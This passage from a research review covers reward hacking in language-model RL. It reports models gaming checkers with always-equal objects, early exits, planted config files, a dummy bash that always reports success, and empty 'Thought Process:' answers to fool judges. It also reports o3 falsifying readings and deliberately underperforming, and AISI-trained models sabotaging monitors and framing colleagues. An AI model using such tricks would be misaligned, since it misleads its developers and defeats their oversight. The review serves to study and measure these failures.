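Comparisons between finished models mix the effect of RL with the effects of everything else the developers did, which is why Thaman calls the DeepSeek comparison observational. V3 went through supervised training on example answers and R1-Zero did not, so some of the gap could come from that difference. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared V3 with R1, a later model that combined RL with supervised training, the increase was 56%, compared with twenty-three-fold for R1-Zero. The tasks also differed, so we can't say how much of the discrepancy comes from the training.

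Capability doesn't account for the pattern either. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of Thaman's tasks, but only o3 cheated on the standard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero, lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Anthropic may have closed loopholes in its training tasks or trained against cheating, and outsiders can't tell which. But all 13 models cheated at least as much on the harder tasks, which had the same shortcuts and took more work to solve without cheating. Whatever kept the Claude models from cheating on the standard tasks was less effective on the harder ones.

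Pan and colleagues found that stronger agents exploit more, but the GPT-5 models showed the opposite pattern on the train puzzles. GPT-5 gave 4 list-style answers in 1,000, GPT-5 mini at high effort more than 80, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest, 368. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, however, the smallest model cheated least. Both results make sense if cheating depends on how hard the exploit is and how hard the honest task is. Any of the GPT-5 models can list trains, but nano solved only 3% of the hardest puzzles honestly, so it had the most to gain from cheating. Fooling a test harness is harder, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model apparently couldn't learn to do it in the time it had. A developer who tests a small pilot model could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much a larger one will cheat.

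Following one model through training removes most of these confounds. In tests by Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen3-8B showed exploit-like behaviour in 3% of cases on a separate coding benchmark after it had seen worked examples, and in 17% after RL. However, the RL environment rewarded cheating, so the result can't show what extra training does when the verifier is sound. It also comes from the same model family as most of the other evidence. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

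## Repeated passes over a fixed set of tasks

In a longer run, the model repeats the same tasks more often, unless the developer keeps adding new ones. With enough repetition, the model can learn facts about individual tasks and their checkers that are useless anywhere else. It might memorise an answer, find a wrong output that one task's tests accept, or settle on a format that earns undue credit because of how one parser (the code that extracts the answer) handles it.

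### The number of passes in a long run

Suppose a developer has a pool of 17,000 tasks and trains on 512 of them per step. One epoch takes about 33 steps, so a 5,000-step run lasts about 150 epochs. With eight rollouts per visit, the model attempts each task about 1,200 times. A 200-step pilot with the same settings lasts only about six epochs, with about 48 attempts at each task.

Suppose the tests for one task accept a certain wrong program, which the model writes in 5% of its rollouts. If each visit to the task raises the odds of that program by 3%, its share is 6% after the pilot's six visits but 82% after 150. If the developer instead used 2.56 million tasks once each, the model would never return to the faulty task, so it could not gain reward from what it had learned about the fault.

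Exploitation of a fault that every task shares can spread much faster, because all 512 tasks in a step can reinforce it. Over the whole run, 2.56 million groups of rollouts can reinforce it, compared with about 150 for a fault in a single task. The number of steps is therefore the better guide to shared faults, and the number of epochs to faults in single tasks. A 200-step pilot could reach 150 epochs with only 680 tasks, but it would leave out 96% of the checkers.

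### Thousands of steps on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Each step used 1,024 rollouts of that problem, and the run lasted about 2,000 steps.

Training accuracy came close to 100% before step 100, but scores on other problems kept rising. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, the model's score rose from 36% to about 74%. By step 1,860, its answers to the sail problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, though its answers to test problems still read normally. This overfitting took more than a million attempts to appear.

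The same experiments allow a rough comparison of different numbers of epochs at the same number of steps. Runs on 7,500 problems and on 1,209 problems both reached their best MATH-500 scores at step 1,160, after about 20 epochs of the larger set and 123 of the smaller. The scores were 75.4% and 75.2%, so six times as much repetition made almost no difference to the best score. However, the two sets came from different collections, and picking the checkpoint with the best test score hides any later decline.

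The model also learned less mathematics than its gains from the single problem suggest. Training with only an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output whether or not the answer is right, raised MATH-500 accuracy to 63.4% within 20 steps. Much of the improvement probably came from better formatting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only five points from training on the same sail problem.

The sail problem also has a faulty checker. Its recorded answer is 12.8, but the true value is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of samples and 12.8 in 6.3%. The model must have switched to the wrong answer to reach near-perfect training accuracy. Wang and colleagues then tried other recorded answers.

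| Recorded answer | Did training accuracy saturate? | Best MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| 12.7 (correct) | Yes | 73.4% |
| 12.8 (slightly wrong) | Yes | 74.8% |
| 4 (wrong, but an answer the model sometimes gave) | Yes | 57.0% |
| A large arbitrary number | No | 64.4% |

Training accuracy saturated whether the label was the correct answer or 4, but the resulting models differed by 16 points on the benchmark. Using a wrong answer that the model could find as the label did more harm than using one that it never produced.

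### Gains from random rewards

A rising score on a separate benchmark doesn't always mean real learning either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics or any checker. It gained 29.1 points with correct rewards.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blamed contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, whose problems were newer than the model, Qwen completed none.

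Their explanation of how random rewards bring out a memorised answer is based on GRPO's limit on each update, here a 20% change in a token's probability in either direction. Under random rewards, the pushes up and down cancel on average while a token stays within the limits. Below the lower limit the net push is upwards, and above the upper limit it is downwards. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can't reach, so any net push is upwards. A token at 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and hardly moves overall. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model is already confident about, which on a memorised problem is the right answer.

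Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, and trained on 700 of them. Performance on 300 others improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random rewards, and collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded. This supports the contamination account, but the arithmetic experiments also used a different kind of reward, which gave partial credit for close answers, while the MATH-500 experiments used all-or-nothing scores.

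Other researchers disagree about the cause. Gupta and Joshi list two rival explanations. One is that the limit on updates strengthens a habit of reasoning in code, and the other is that stronger models gain from random rewards whether or not they have seen the benchmark. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is, and notes that researchers had found contamination only in validation sets such as MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B too, but not in Llama or OLMo. It also found a small gain on LiveMathBench. The gain came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the model got better at presenting solutions it could already reach.

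Under either account, the memorised answers in this dispute came from pretraining, not from repeated RL epochs, so the experiments are weak evidence that long runs cause memorisation. They are better evidence that a benchmark older than the model can make training look more effective than it was. That concern also applies to the one-problem result, which used a smaller model from the same Qwen family.

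### Training success that outruns held-out scores

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show the effect of more epochs more clearly in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the MATH training set, with eight rollouts per problem. Training and validation scores rose together for the first five epochs. Over the next 15, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while validation accuracy stayed at about 72%.

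On two harder benchmarks, average accuracy barely changed over those 15 epochs, from 37.3% to 37.7%. But the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, so it was losing some of its less common ways of reaching an answer. *RLoop* (2025) likewise found that a model kept learning to solve new validation problems while forgetting how to solve others, which can leave the overall score flat.

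By the end of the 20 epochs, problems that the model solved in seven or eight of its eight attempts made up 64.3% of training, up from 16.0%. When the model solves nearly every attempt, legitimate solutions provide less training signal to compete with an exploit, but Chen and colleagues did not look for exploits. Epochs and steps rose together, so the run can't show whether repetition caused the increase. Testing this would require a second run with the same number of steps and a larger pool of problems.

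### Wrong answers that a single task's checker accepts

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the closest test of faults in individual checkers. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps, five times with the original tests (about three per task) and five times with a larger set (about 105 per task). Zhang also used the larger set to score both groups of models on 292 held-out tasks.

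Training on the weaker tests gave 8.4 points more reward, but the models trained on the stronger tests did only 0.2 points better on the held-out tasks. Among rollouts rewarded by the weaker tests, 14.5% failed the stronger tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how often the weaker tests wrongly passed them. These rates predicted how wrong rewards would be distributed across tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs, which suggests that training mostly rewarded existing mistakes and taught few new ones.

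The model had some incentive to learn the faults. In about 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded rollout, every rewarded program failed the stronger tests, so all the positive reinforcement went to faulty programs. Zhang then ran two other small models for 800 steps on the same 250 tasks and again found no growth, although for one of them the experiment would have missed a rise of about four points nearly two times in three. The number of epochs may still have been modest. Over 800 steps, each task in the batch adds 3.2 epochs, so a batch of eight tasks would give about 26 epochs, and reaching 150 epochs would take a batch of about 47.

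Whether a fault grows may depend on how many tasks share it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems whose verifier accepted one wrong answer per problem. Training ran for 400 steps, each a full pass over the problems. Initially, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, that share fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64, the share averaged 16.0%, with large differences between runs.

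Li and colleagues attribute the effect of how many problems accept the same wrong answer to shared weights. Each problem that accepts the answer makes the model more likely to give it, while each problem that rejects it makes the model less likely to. When they gave every problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing an answer no longer made a difference. At three times the learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points when every problem accepted the same one, but a wrong answer accepted on only one problem still declined. At the two largest learning rates, even wrong answers accepted on one problem became more common, and accuracy fell sharply.

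The model had only about 100,000 parameters, and its designers had included the wrong answers in its earlier training. A large language model can store far more about each task, which might weaken the effect of tasks that reject an answer. Li and colleagues suggest that their result explains why cheating spread in Countdown-Code, where one trick works on every puzzle, while Zhang saw no growth. They haven't tested this on language models.

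Between these extremes, a fault can affect one category of task. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test environment for AI agents, reports a training run that used the environment's judge model as a reward. In search tasks, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code-like strings into its output, and the judge accepted them. Adding a style check stopped this.

These experiments provide little direct evidence that more epochs cause checker exploits. Zhang used realistic faults but found no growth in exploits in small models. Chen and colleagues found a widening gap between training and validation scores but did not measure exploits. Li and colleagues ran many epochs in a toy setting, where most one-task faults shrank.

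### Telling learning, memory and checker faults apart

Real learning, memorised answers and learned checker faults can all produce the same rising reward curve. Moya and colleagues show that logging more of the run, even every probability and gradient, doesn't distinguish these cases if the checker is the only source of information about correctness. They can be separated by also testing the model on new tasks with the training checker and on the training tasks with a stricter checker.

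| What the model has learned | New tasks, training checker | Training tasks, stricter checker |
|---|---|---|
| How to do the tasks | High | High |
| Correct answers to particular tasks | Low | High |
| A fault in one task's checker | Low | Low |
| A fault that many checkers share | High | Low |

A real model will show a mixture of these patterns, so the useful measurement is the change in each score between checkpoints. The new tasks must be written after the model's pretraining data was collected, or memorised answers will raise the score on them.

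Testing on new tasks can miss a fault in the verifier if the same verifier is used for training and testing. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model for 150 steps against a verifier that was too lenient, and used an exact checker to score it on unseen tasks. The lenient verifier gave the final model a score of 0.940, but its exact score had dropped from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

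When no exact checker exists, a stronger judge can be used instead. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of judge models to recheck the criteria that the training judge began to credit during RL. Even with a training judge that agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the panel rejected between 15% and 28% of the newly credited criteria, and this share showed no upward trend over the run.

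*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes a simpler measure, the share of answers that the training checker accepts and a strict one rejects. A developer could compute it at every checkpoint from saved rollouts. The measure tends to overstate cheating because strict checkers make mistakes too. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that the stronger tests had rejected in the main experiment and could confirm only 47.6% as wrong. The others failed for reasons such as errors in the stronger tests, invalid test inputs or time limits.

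### Making new tasks

Developers can avoid repetition by generating new tasks. This is very easy for arithmetic, since a program can write unlimited problems and compute the answers. It is harder for coding, although Cursor's method of deleting a feature and asking the model to rebuild it can produce many tasks from one codebase. Avoiding all reuse in the 5,000-step example would take about 150 times as many tasks as the original pool contained.

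Each new environment also brings a new checker, which may be faulty. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compared its own command-line agent with one trained on 3,500 environments picked at random from a larger public collection, and the second agent did clearly worse on average. Some environments in that collection gave full reward to agents that found leaked answers or skipped unchecked parts of the task, and others gave zero to correct solutions. A developer who enlarges the pool without checking the new environments gives the model fewer chances to memorise each task, but may add faults that several tasks share, which the model can learn to exploit without revisiting the same task.

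## What openly published long training runs report

Most of the experiments with planted exploits stopped within a few hundred steps. NVIDIA trained a small reasoning model for several thousand steps and published its methods and the final weights. Nobody planted a loophole in these runs, so they show what developers notice when they train for much longer than in a pilot and have no particular exploit in mind. The open projects that did report cheating either planted the loopholes themselves or ran for a short time.

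### NVIDIA's runs of 2,000 and 3,000 steps

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes training one model in eight successive stages. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It trained on 40,000 mathematics problems, 24,000 coding problems, 25,000 science problems, 37,000 logic puzzles and 10,000 exercises in following instructions, and programs scored its answers to all of them.

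The paper mentions stable training "over hundreds of thousands of steps", which seems implausible because the whole project used about 16,000 chip-hours on 32 chips, or roughly 500 hours. Even 200,000 steps would leave nine seconds for each, and the model would have to write some 4,000 long answers in that time. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* gives more plausible figures of 2,000 steps for the first version of the method, ProRL (prolonged RL), and more than 3,000 for the second. It gives a few hundred steps for conventional runs.

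If the eight stages came to 2,000 steps of 256 problems with 16 rollouts each, the model produced about 8 million rollouts. An exploit with a base rate of one in a million would have appeared about eight times. But the run made only about four passes over its 136,000 tasks, so it provides little evidence about faults in individual checkers that a model learns to exploit by repeating the same task.

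NVIDIA's researchers also sampled at a temperature of 1.2. Higher temperatures make the model choose unlikely tokens more often. In a choice between two tokens, one that comes up once in 10,000 times at a temperature of 1 comes up about once in 2,150 times at 1.2. They chose this temperature to keep the model's answers varied, because long runs tend to narrow them, but it would also have helped the model find rare exploits.

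During training they tracked the variety and length of the answers, the distance from a reference model, and scores on held-out problems, but they did not measure a hack rate. They regarded reward hacking as a weakness of learned reward models that program-checked rewards avoid. The train puzzles of Helff and colleagues are a counterexample, because a program checked those too and it accepted bare lists of answers.

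NVIDIA's verifiers also had gaps. A mathematics answer passed if either of two checkers accepted it, so a wrong answer had to get past only one. Coding answers earned the fraction of tests they passed, so a program that always prints "No" would earn part of the reward on many yes-or-no problems. Nothing in the results suggests that the model exploited these gaps, but the researchers had no measurement that would have shown it.

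Compared with the starting model, average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in coding, which would be surprising if exploits had replaced real problem-solving skill. The 54.8% gain on logic puzzles is harder to interpret. The same verifier scored the puzzles in training and in testing, so a fault in it could go unnoticed. Some of the gain also came from better formatting. The starting model kept writing its answers in the boxed style used for mathematics instead of the tags the puzzles asked for, so it failed even simple arithmetic puzzles.

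### Answers that did not stop

In the first stage, answers got shorter to fit a limit of about 8,000 tokens, then grew longer as held-out scores improved. In the third stage, their length jumped, mainly because the model had begun to repeat its answers without ending them. NVIDIA's researchers then penalised answers that did not end properly, and lengths fell modestly.

This jump in repetition is the closest thing to a late exploit in the published run, although it is a borderline case. The verifier gave credit for the answer whether or not the model stopped, so repetition was not penalized, but it may not have increased the reward either. Instruction-following tasks were also added in the third stage, so the jump could have come from the new tasks rather than the amount of training. A pilot of the first stage would have missed it in either case.

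The second version of ProRL adds a reward for brevity that falls along a cosine curve as answers get longer, reaching its lowest value at the token limit. The reward alternates between on and off, for example on for 100 updates and off for 500, so that the model doesn't settle into answers that are too short. A checkpoint's answer length therefore depends partly on when in the cycle it was saved.

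A brevity reward could encourage short wrong answers on tasks the model can't solve, because length would be the only difference between rollouts, just as "silver" was in Prime Intellect's experiment. NVIDIA's method avoids this through dynamic sampling, which discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong. But dynamic sampling also raises an exploit's share of the batch, because when the model can't solve a task honestly, a group is kept only if it contains a false pass.

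Other teams handle format and length differently. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a science-reasoning model trained on two chips. Its reward multiplies the accuracy score by the format score, so a well-formatted wrong answer earns nothing. Training also leaves out answers that hit the length limit, which stops the model from learning from incomplete work. This could encourage rambling, because the model is penalized for a wrong answer only if it finishes within the limit.

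### The decline after step 3,000

NVIDIA's post on the second version reported that performance kept improving with more steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping group of researchers, reported that the same model had plateaued by step 3,000. Further training with 16 rollouts per problem lowered its mathematics scores, and raising the number to 512 improved them again.

The proposed explanation is that when an update changes the probabilities of sampled tokens, the probabilities of tokens that appear in no rollout also shift, because they must all sum to one. Some of the probability these unsampled tokens lose may belong to correct answers. A token with a 5% chance of being picked will be missing from every rollout 44% of the time with 16 rollouts, but almost never with 512. The proof covers a single update, and a simulation of many updates gave similar results.

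Late reward exploitation would also make held-out scores fall as training continues. The recovery with 512 rollouts is weak evidence against that explanation. An exploit used once in 1,000 rollouts appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 but in 40% of groups of 512, so the larger groups should have made the model more likely to learn it. Rescoring saved training answers from before and after step 3,000 with a stricter checker would be a more direct test.

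### A judge that accepted "Thought process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report unmistakable reward hacking in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, and a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each answer matched a reference answer. Partway through, answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model surged. When they gave the finished model 5,000 new questions, 94.3% of its answers consisted entirely of "Thought Process:" and another 3% of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty answers correct.

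The run was short, with one pass over 30,000 questions in about 234 batches of 128. At four rollouts per question, the model wrote about 120,000 answers. The case shows how completely an exploit can take over, but this one didn't need a long run.

It's less clear why the exploit came so early. At the rate Lyu and colleagues measured in an untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, 120,000 answers would contain only about 13 such phrases, but exploits in their experiments needed at least 234 rewards. Zhao and colleagues started from a larger pretrained model, which may have stopped after an opening phrase much more often. Most worked answers begin with such a phrase, so the model only had to learn to stop there.

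Zhao and colleagues then tested judges by giving them ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon. The 72-billion-parameter judge from the failed run accepted "Thought process:" 67% to 91% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Across all ten responses and five benchmarks, it accepted 66.8%, compared with 12.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model. Yet the larger judge agreed better with human graders on ordinary answers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the answer they were given. Removing the question from the prompt cut the large judge's error rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero, but on general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

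They also trained new judges on 20,000 examples of solutions cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. These judges almost never accepted any of the ten responses, none of which had been in the training data. That is encouraging, but the test used a fixed list, whereas RL searches for any response a judge still accepts. GPT-4o also accepted phrases similar to the original ones, including "Let's do this step by step.", which it accepted as the answer to half of the school arithmetic questions.

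### The UK AI Security Institute's reproduction

Anthropic had reported that a model that learned to cheat in the company's coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tested whether the same thing would happen in models that anyone can download. They trained two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion.

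The tasks were contest programming problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not solve in a single try. A solution could pass the tests dishonestly using the same three tricks as in Beigi and colleagues' experiment: the always-equal object, the early exit and the planted configuration file. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and laying out the reasoning in the required format earned 1.

In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the researchers trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers about the loopholes, then ran RL without mentioning them. A third version combined the two by accident. The rate of wider misbehaviour is an average over six tests, including whether the model sabotages a monitoring system and whether it frames a colleague.

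| How the models learned of the loopholes | Olmo models | GPT-OSS models | Highest listed rate of wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Cheated at most settings | Cheated at most settings | 6.4% (Olmo 32B) |
| Invented documents | Cheated in every run | Did not learn to cheat | 12.8% (Olmo 7B) |
| Both | Cheated in every run | Cheated in every run | 14.8% (Olmo 7B) |

The GPT-OSS results show that a hack rate can stay flat even when models are able to cheat. The models had learned from documents that the tricks exist, and they used them when the prompt described them. But before RL, models that had read the documents almost never cheated unless something in the prompt encouraged it, so RL had very few examples of cheating to reinforce. With such a prompt, the same models learned to cheat on the same problems.

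Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than cheating. Most of it came from the monitoring test and the colleague test. In the colleague test, one Olmo 7B model trained on the documents misbehaved 65% of the time. GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed when the prompt described the loopholes, and in the combined version it misbehaved less than before training. Some of the effect came from other parts of the training. The documents alone raised the misbehaviour rate for Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any RL, and a comparison run of Olmo 7B with the loopholes closed also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. For most models the researchers picked the checkpoint just after cheating peaked, so the rates don't show how misbehaviour develops with further training.

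### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

AISI's researchers also varied a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward in proportion to how far the model's outputs have moved from those of a reference model. The penalty's strength, β, was 0, 0.005 or 0.02 in the main comparison. Olmo 32B generally learned to cheat sooner when β was lower, but all four models learned to cheat at most settings. The penalty seems to delay exploits but not reliably prevent them.

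The penalty may also hide the exploit. In a pair of runs that differed only in β, the models cheated about equally often, but with β at 0.02 the reasoning was much more likely to work through the problem honestly and then end in a cheating solution. One possible reason is that the penalty applies to every unusual token, so a model is penalized less if it keeps a long stretch of ordinary reasoning and changes only the few lines of code that earn the reward. Golechha and colleagues don't claim to have established the effect, because they had only two such comparisons and did not repeat them with other random seeds. If the effect holds, a developer who looks for cheating by reading the model's reasoning would find less of it in runs that use this penalty.

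Published recipes differ on whether to use a KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* sets its coefficient, β, to 0.0001 and argues that a small penalty keeps a long run stable when the starting model can already reason. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) omits the penalty, as does *Aryabhata 2*, which was trained on hardware that couldn't hold a second model in memory. AISI's nonzero settings were 50 to 200 times the value in *Scaling Up RL*, though the two codebases may scale the term differently.

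NVIDIA also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, every 200 to 500 steps in the second version of ProRL. The penalty then limits only how far the model has moved since the last replacement. This loses much of the early-stopping effect that Gao and colleagues found, because a model that has begun to cheat becomes the new reference.

In several of AISI's longest runs, the reward collapsed to almost zero after the model had learned to cheat. With further training, the model learned to cheat again, more robustly than the first time. AISI's researchers couldn't explain this pattern. Someone who examined only a checkpoint from the collapse would have concluded that the model didn't cheat.

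### Cheating learned by RL alone

Another group of researchers trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, without the prompt or the documents. They used a varied set of coding environments with loopholes and never told the models that the loopholes existed. They changed the mix of environments during training to encourage exploration, and used no KL penalty.

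Both models learned to cheat by overwriting tests, reading the expected outputs from files and doing slow calculations before a timer started. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. The researchers had designed one environment so that the model couldn't overwrite its tests or tailor answers to them, and they expected that cheating would require thinking about each problem. GPT-OSS eventually learned to replace bash, the program that runs commands, with a dummy that always reports success, which worked on every problem.

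The result also suggests that AISI's null result was due more to its tasks and the length of its runs than to a lasting resistance to cheating in GPT-OSS 120B. When the model trained on AISI's contest problems, it found none of three tricks it had read about, but in more varied environments it found many that it had not read about. Kimi similarly cheated in some environments but never discovered how to cheat in one set of software-repair tasks.

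Reward hacking carried over to new environments, but unevenly. The trained models often tried one trick and gave up if it failed. Both models showed almost no wider misbehaviour on the six kinds of test that AISI used, except on a monitoring test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. For a while the researchers added a prompt that called cheating a sign of a broken model, because they thought breaking such a rule might teach broader disobedience. The hack rate dipped, then recovered, and the models still behaved normally elsewhere.

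Several things may explain why AISI saw some wider misbehaviour and this group saw none. Both models could become broadly misaligned, and did when the group trained them on examples of bad behaviour. A varied set of loopholes may teach separate tricks, whereas three tricks that always work may teach a more general attitude. AISI's documents may have linked cheating with bad character, but its prompted runs, which used no documents, also produced some misbehaviour. The group also says its training may have been too short or poorly tuned.

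### What silence about exploits is worth

If a paper about a long run doesn't mention exploits, that is stronger evidence that none occurred when the researchers looked hard for them. Suppose half of all long runs develop a serious exploit. If a team takes no measurements and would notice and report an exploit only 10% of the time, the lack of a report lowers the probability that its run had one from 50% to 47%. If the team rechecks saved answers in a way that catches 90% of exploits, a clean report lowers the probability to 9%. NVIDIA's runs are closer to the first case, although their benchmark gains are some evidence against a serious exploit.

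The NVIDIA runs also offered fewer ways to cheat than many current runs. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote a single answer to each mathematics or contest problem, so it couldn't search a codebase for leftover files the way Cursor's model did. Even if a careful audit found no cheating in 3,000 steps of such training, that would be little evidence about 3,000 steps of training with tools.

Developers also repair their checkers before and during training, and papers usually describe the version that worked. NVIDIA cut its science set from 274,000 problems to 25,000, partly by discarding those whose recorded answer disagreed with DeepSeek-R1's. This is good practice, but it removes some faults before anyone can see whether a model would learn to exploit them in a long run. NVIDIA also disclosed that it added the penalty for endless answers between stages. A team that found a broken verifier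 at step 2,000, fixed it and restarted training could publish only the second run without saying anything untrue.

Problems that appear late in a run are especially easy to leave out of published reports. Near the end of its GPT-OSS run, the group that used RL alone saw the model produce random tokens in a small fraction of rollouts, and discarded that part of the run. The group disclosed this, but a less candid one could have ended its account slightly earlier. For wider misbehaviour, selective publication may have the opposite effect and make it look easier to produce than it is, since researchers have described private attempts to produce it through RL that failed and were never written up.

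Others can check some of this later using published weights. NVIDIA released a finished model, which outsiders can test for a tendency to cheat, but they can't tell from the final weights when the tendency began. AISI released numbered checkpoints from its runs, so outsiders can remeasure when cheating began, using a different threshold or a stricter judge.

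## Checkpoints of one OpenAI run compared

Leading AI companies usually release only the finished model, so outsiders rarely learn how it changed during training. OpenAI's o3 is the main exception. Researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, have compared checkpoints from one stretch of its RL training, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. They measured how often the model reasoned about its grader (their word for the verifier) and how much its behaviour depended on what it thought the grader would reward. They did not track the spread of a particular exploit.

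### Reasoning about the grader

In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the word for any reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, a model metagames if, while writing code, it reasons about which hidden tests will run after it submits. This counts even if the model doesn't decide whether it is in training or in a test, or guesses wrong about the scoring.

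A narrower category is alignment-evaluation awareness, in which the model remarks that it seems to be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The 2025 paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that the rate of such remarks on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% over this stretch of training, although the training included no alignment tasks. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability, such as hard engineering problems. Metagaming in the broad sense, as judged by a monitor that read the model's reasoning, rose on both kinds of test.

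Over the same stretch, the model did not get significantly better at telling test transcripts from real ones when researchers asked it to. So the change seems to be more in what the model tended to think about than in what it could work out.

Most of the detail comes from five tests. In one, the model fills in a private survey about upgrades it might receive, then has to give a copy to a safety board that will refuse the upgrades if the answers look power-seeking. In another, it learns that a high score on a quiz will stop its deployment. The others involve an impossible coding task, readings that exceed a permitted limit, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The late checkpoint metagamed often in these tests, and safety training raised the rate in some and lowered it in others.

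| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, production o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| High score stops deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Readings above a limit | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the last two tests, misbehaviour rose or fell with metagaming. The share of samples in which the model falsified the readings fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, while deliberate underperformance on the quiz rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model that stopped metagaming about the readings had changed its motives or had only stopped writing them down.

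Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming during RL, since metagaming increased steadily in the test with the readings while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The incentive in the task mattered more. Remarks about being evaluated became more common over training when a high quiz score would stop deployment, but not when a low score would.

Late in the stretch, the model also used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and more often to mean something outside the task that was judging the model. Noticing this took extensive manual review. A developer who searched the reasoning only for words such as "grader" would have undercounted metagaming at the late checkpoint.

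### A measure built from opposite documents

A model that seeks the grader's approval and one that tries to serve the user behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing the model's beliefs about the grader's preferences. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

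Højmark and colleagues chose three coding habits that have no correct answer, such as whether to write text in single or double quotation marks. For each habit, a language model generated about 4,600 documents (memos, news articles, academic papers) describing a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one option, and another 4,600 in which a rival authority favors the other. The rival was the user community, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, with prompts that didn't mention anyone's preferences. The documents described what each authority rewards but never how AI models behave, so the model couldn't imitate an example.

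The documents describe a rival authority because earlier versions described only one authority, and models inferred from it what the others wanted. For example, a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned about the invented EU law and reasoned that the leadership would want to comply.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, defines the measure as a simple difference between the two copies:

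grader gap = R(grader wants f, rival wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, rival wants f),

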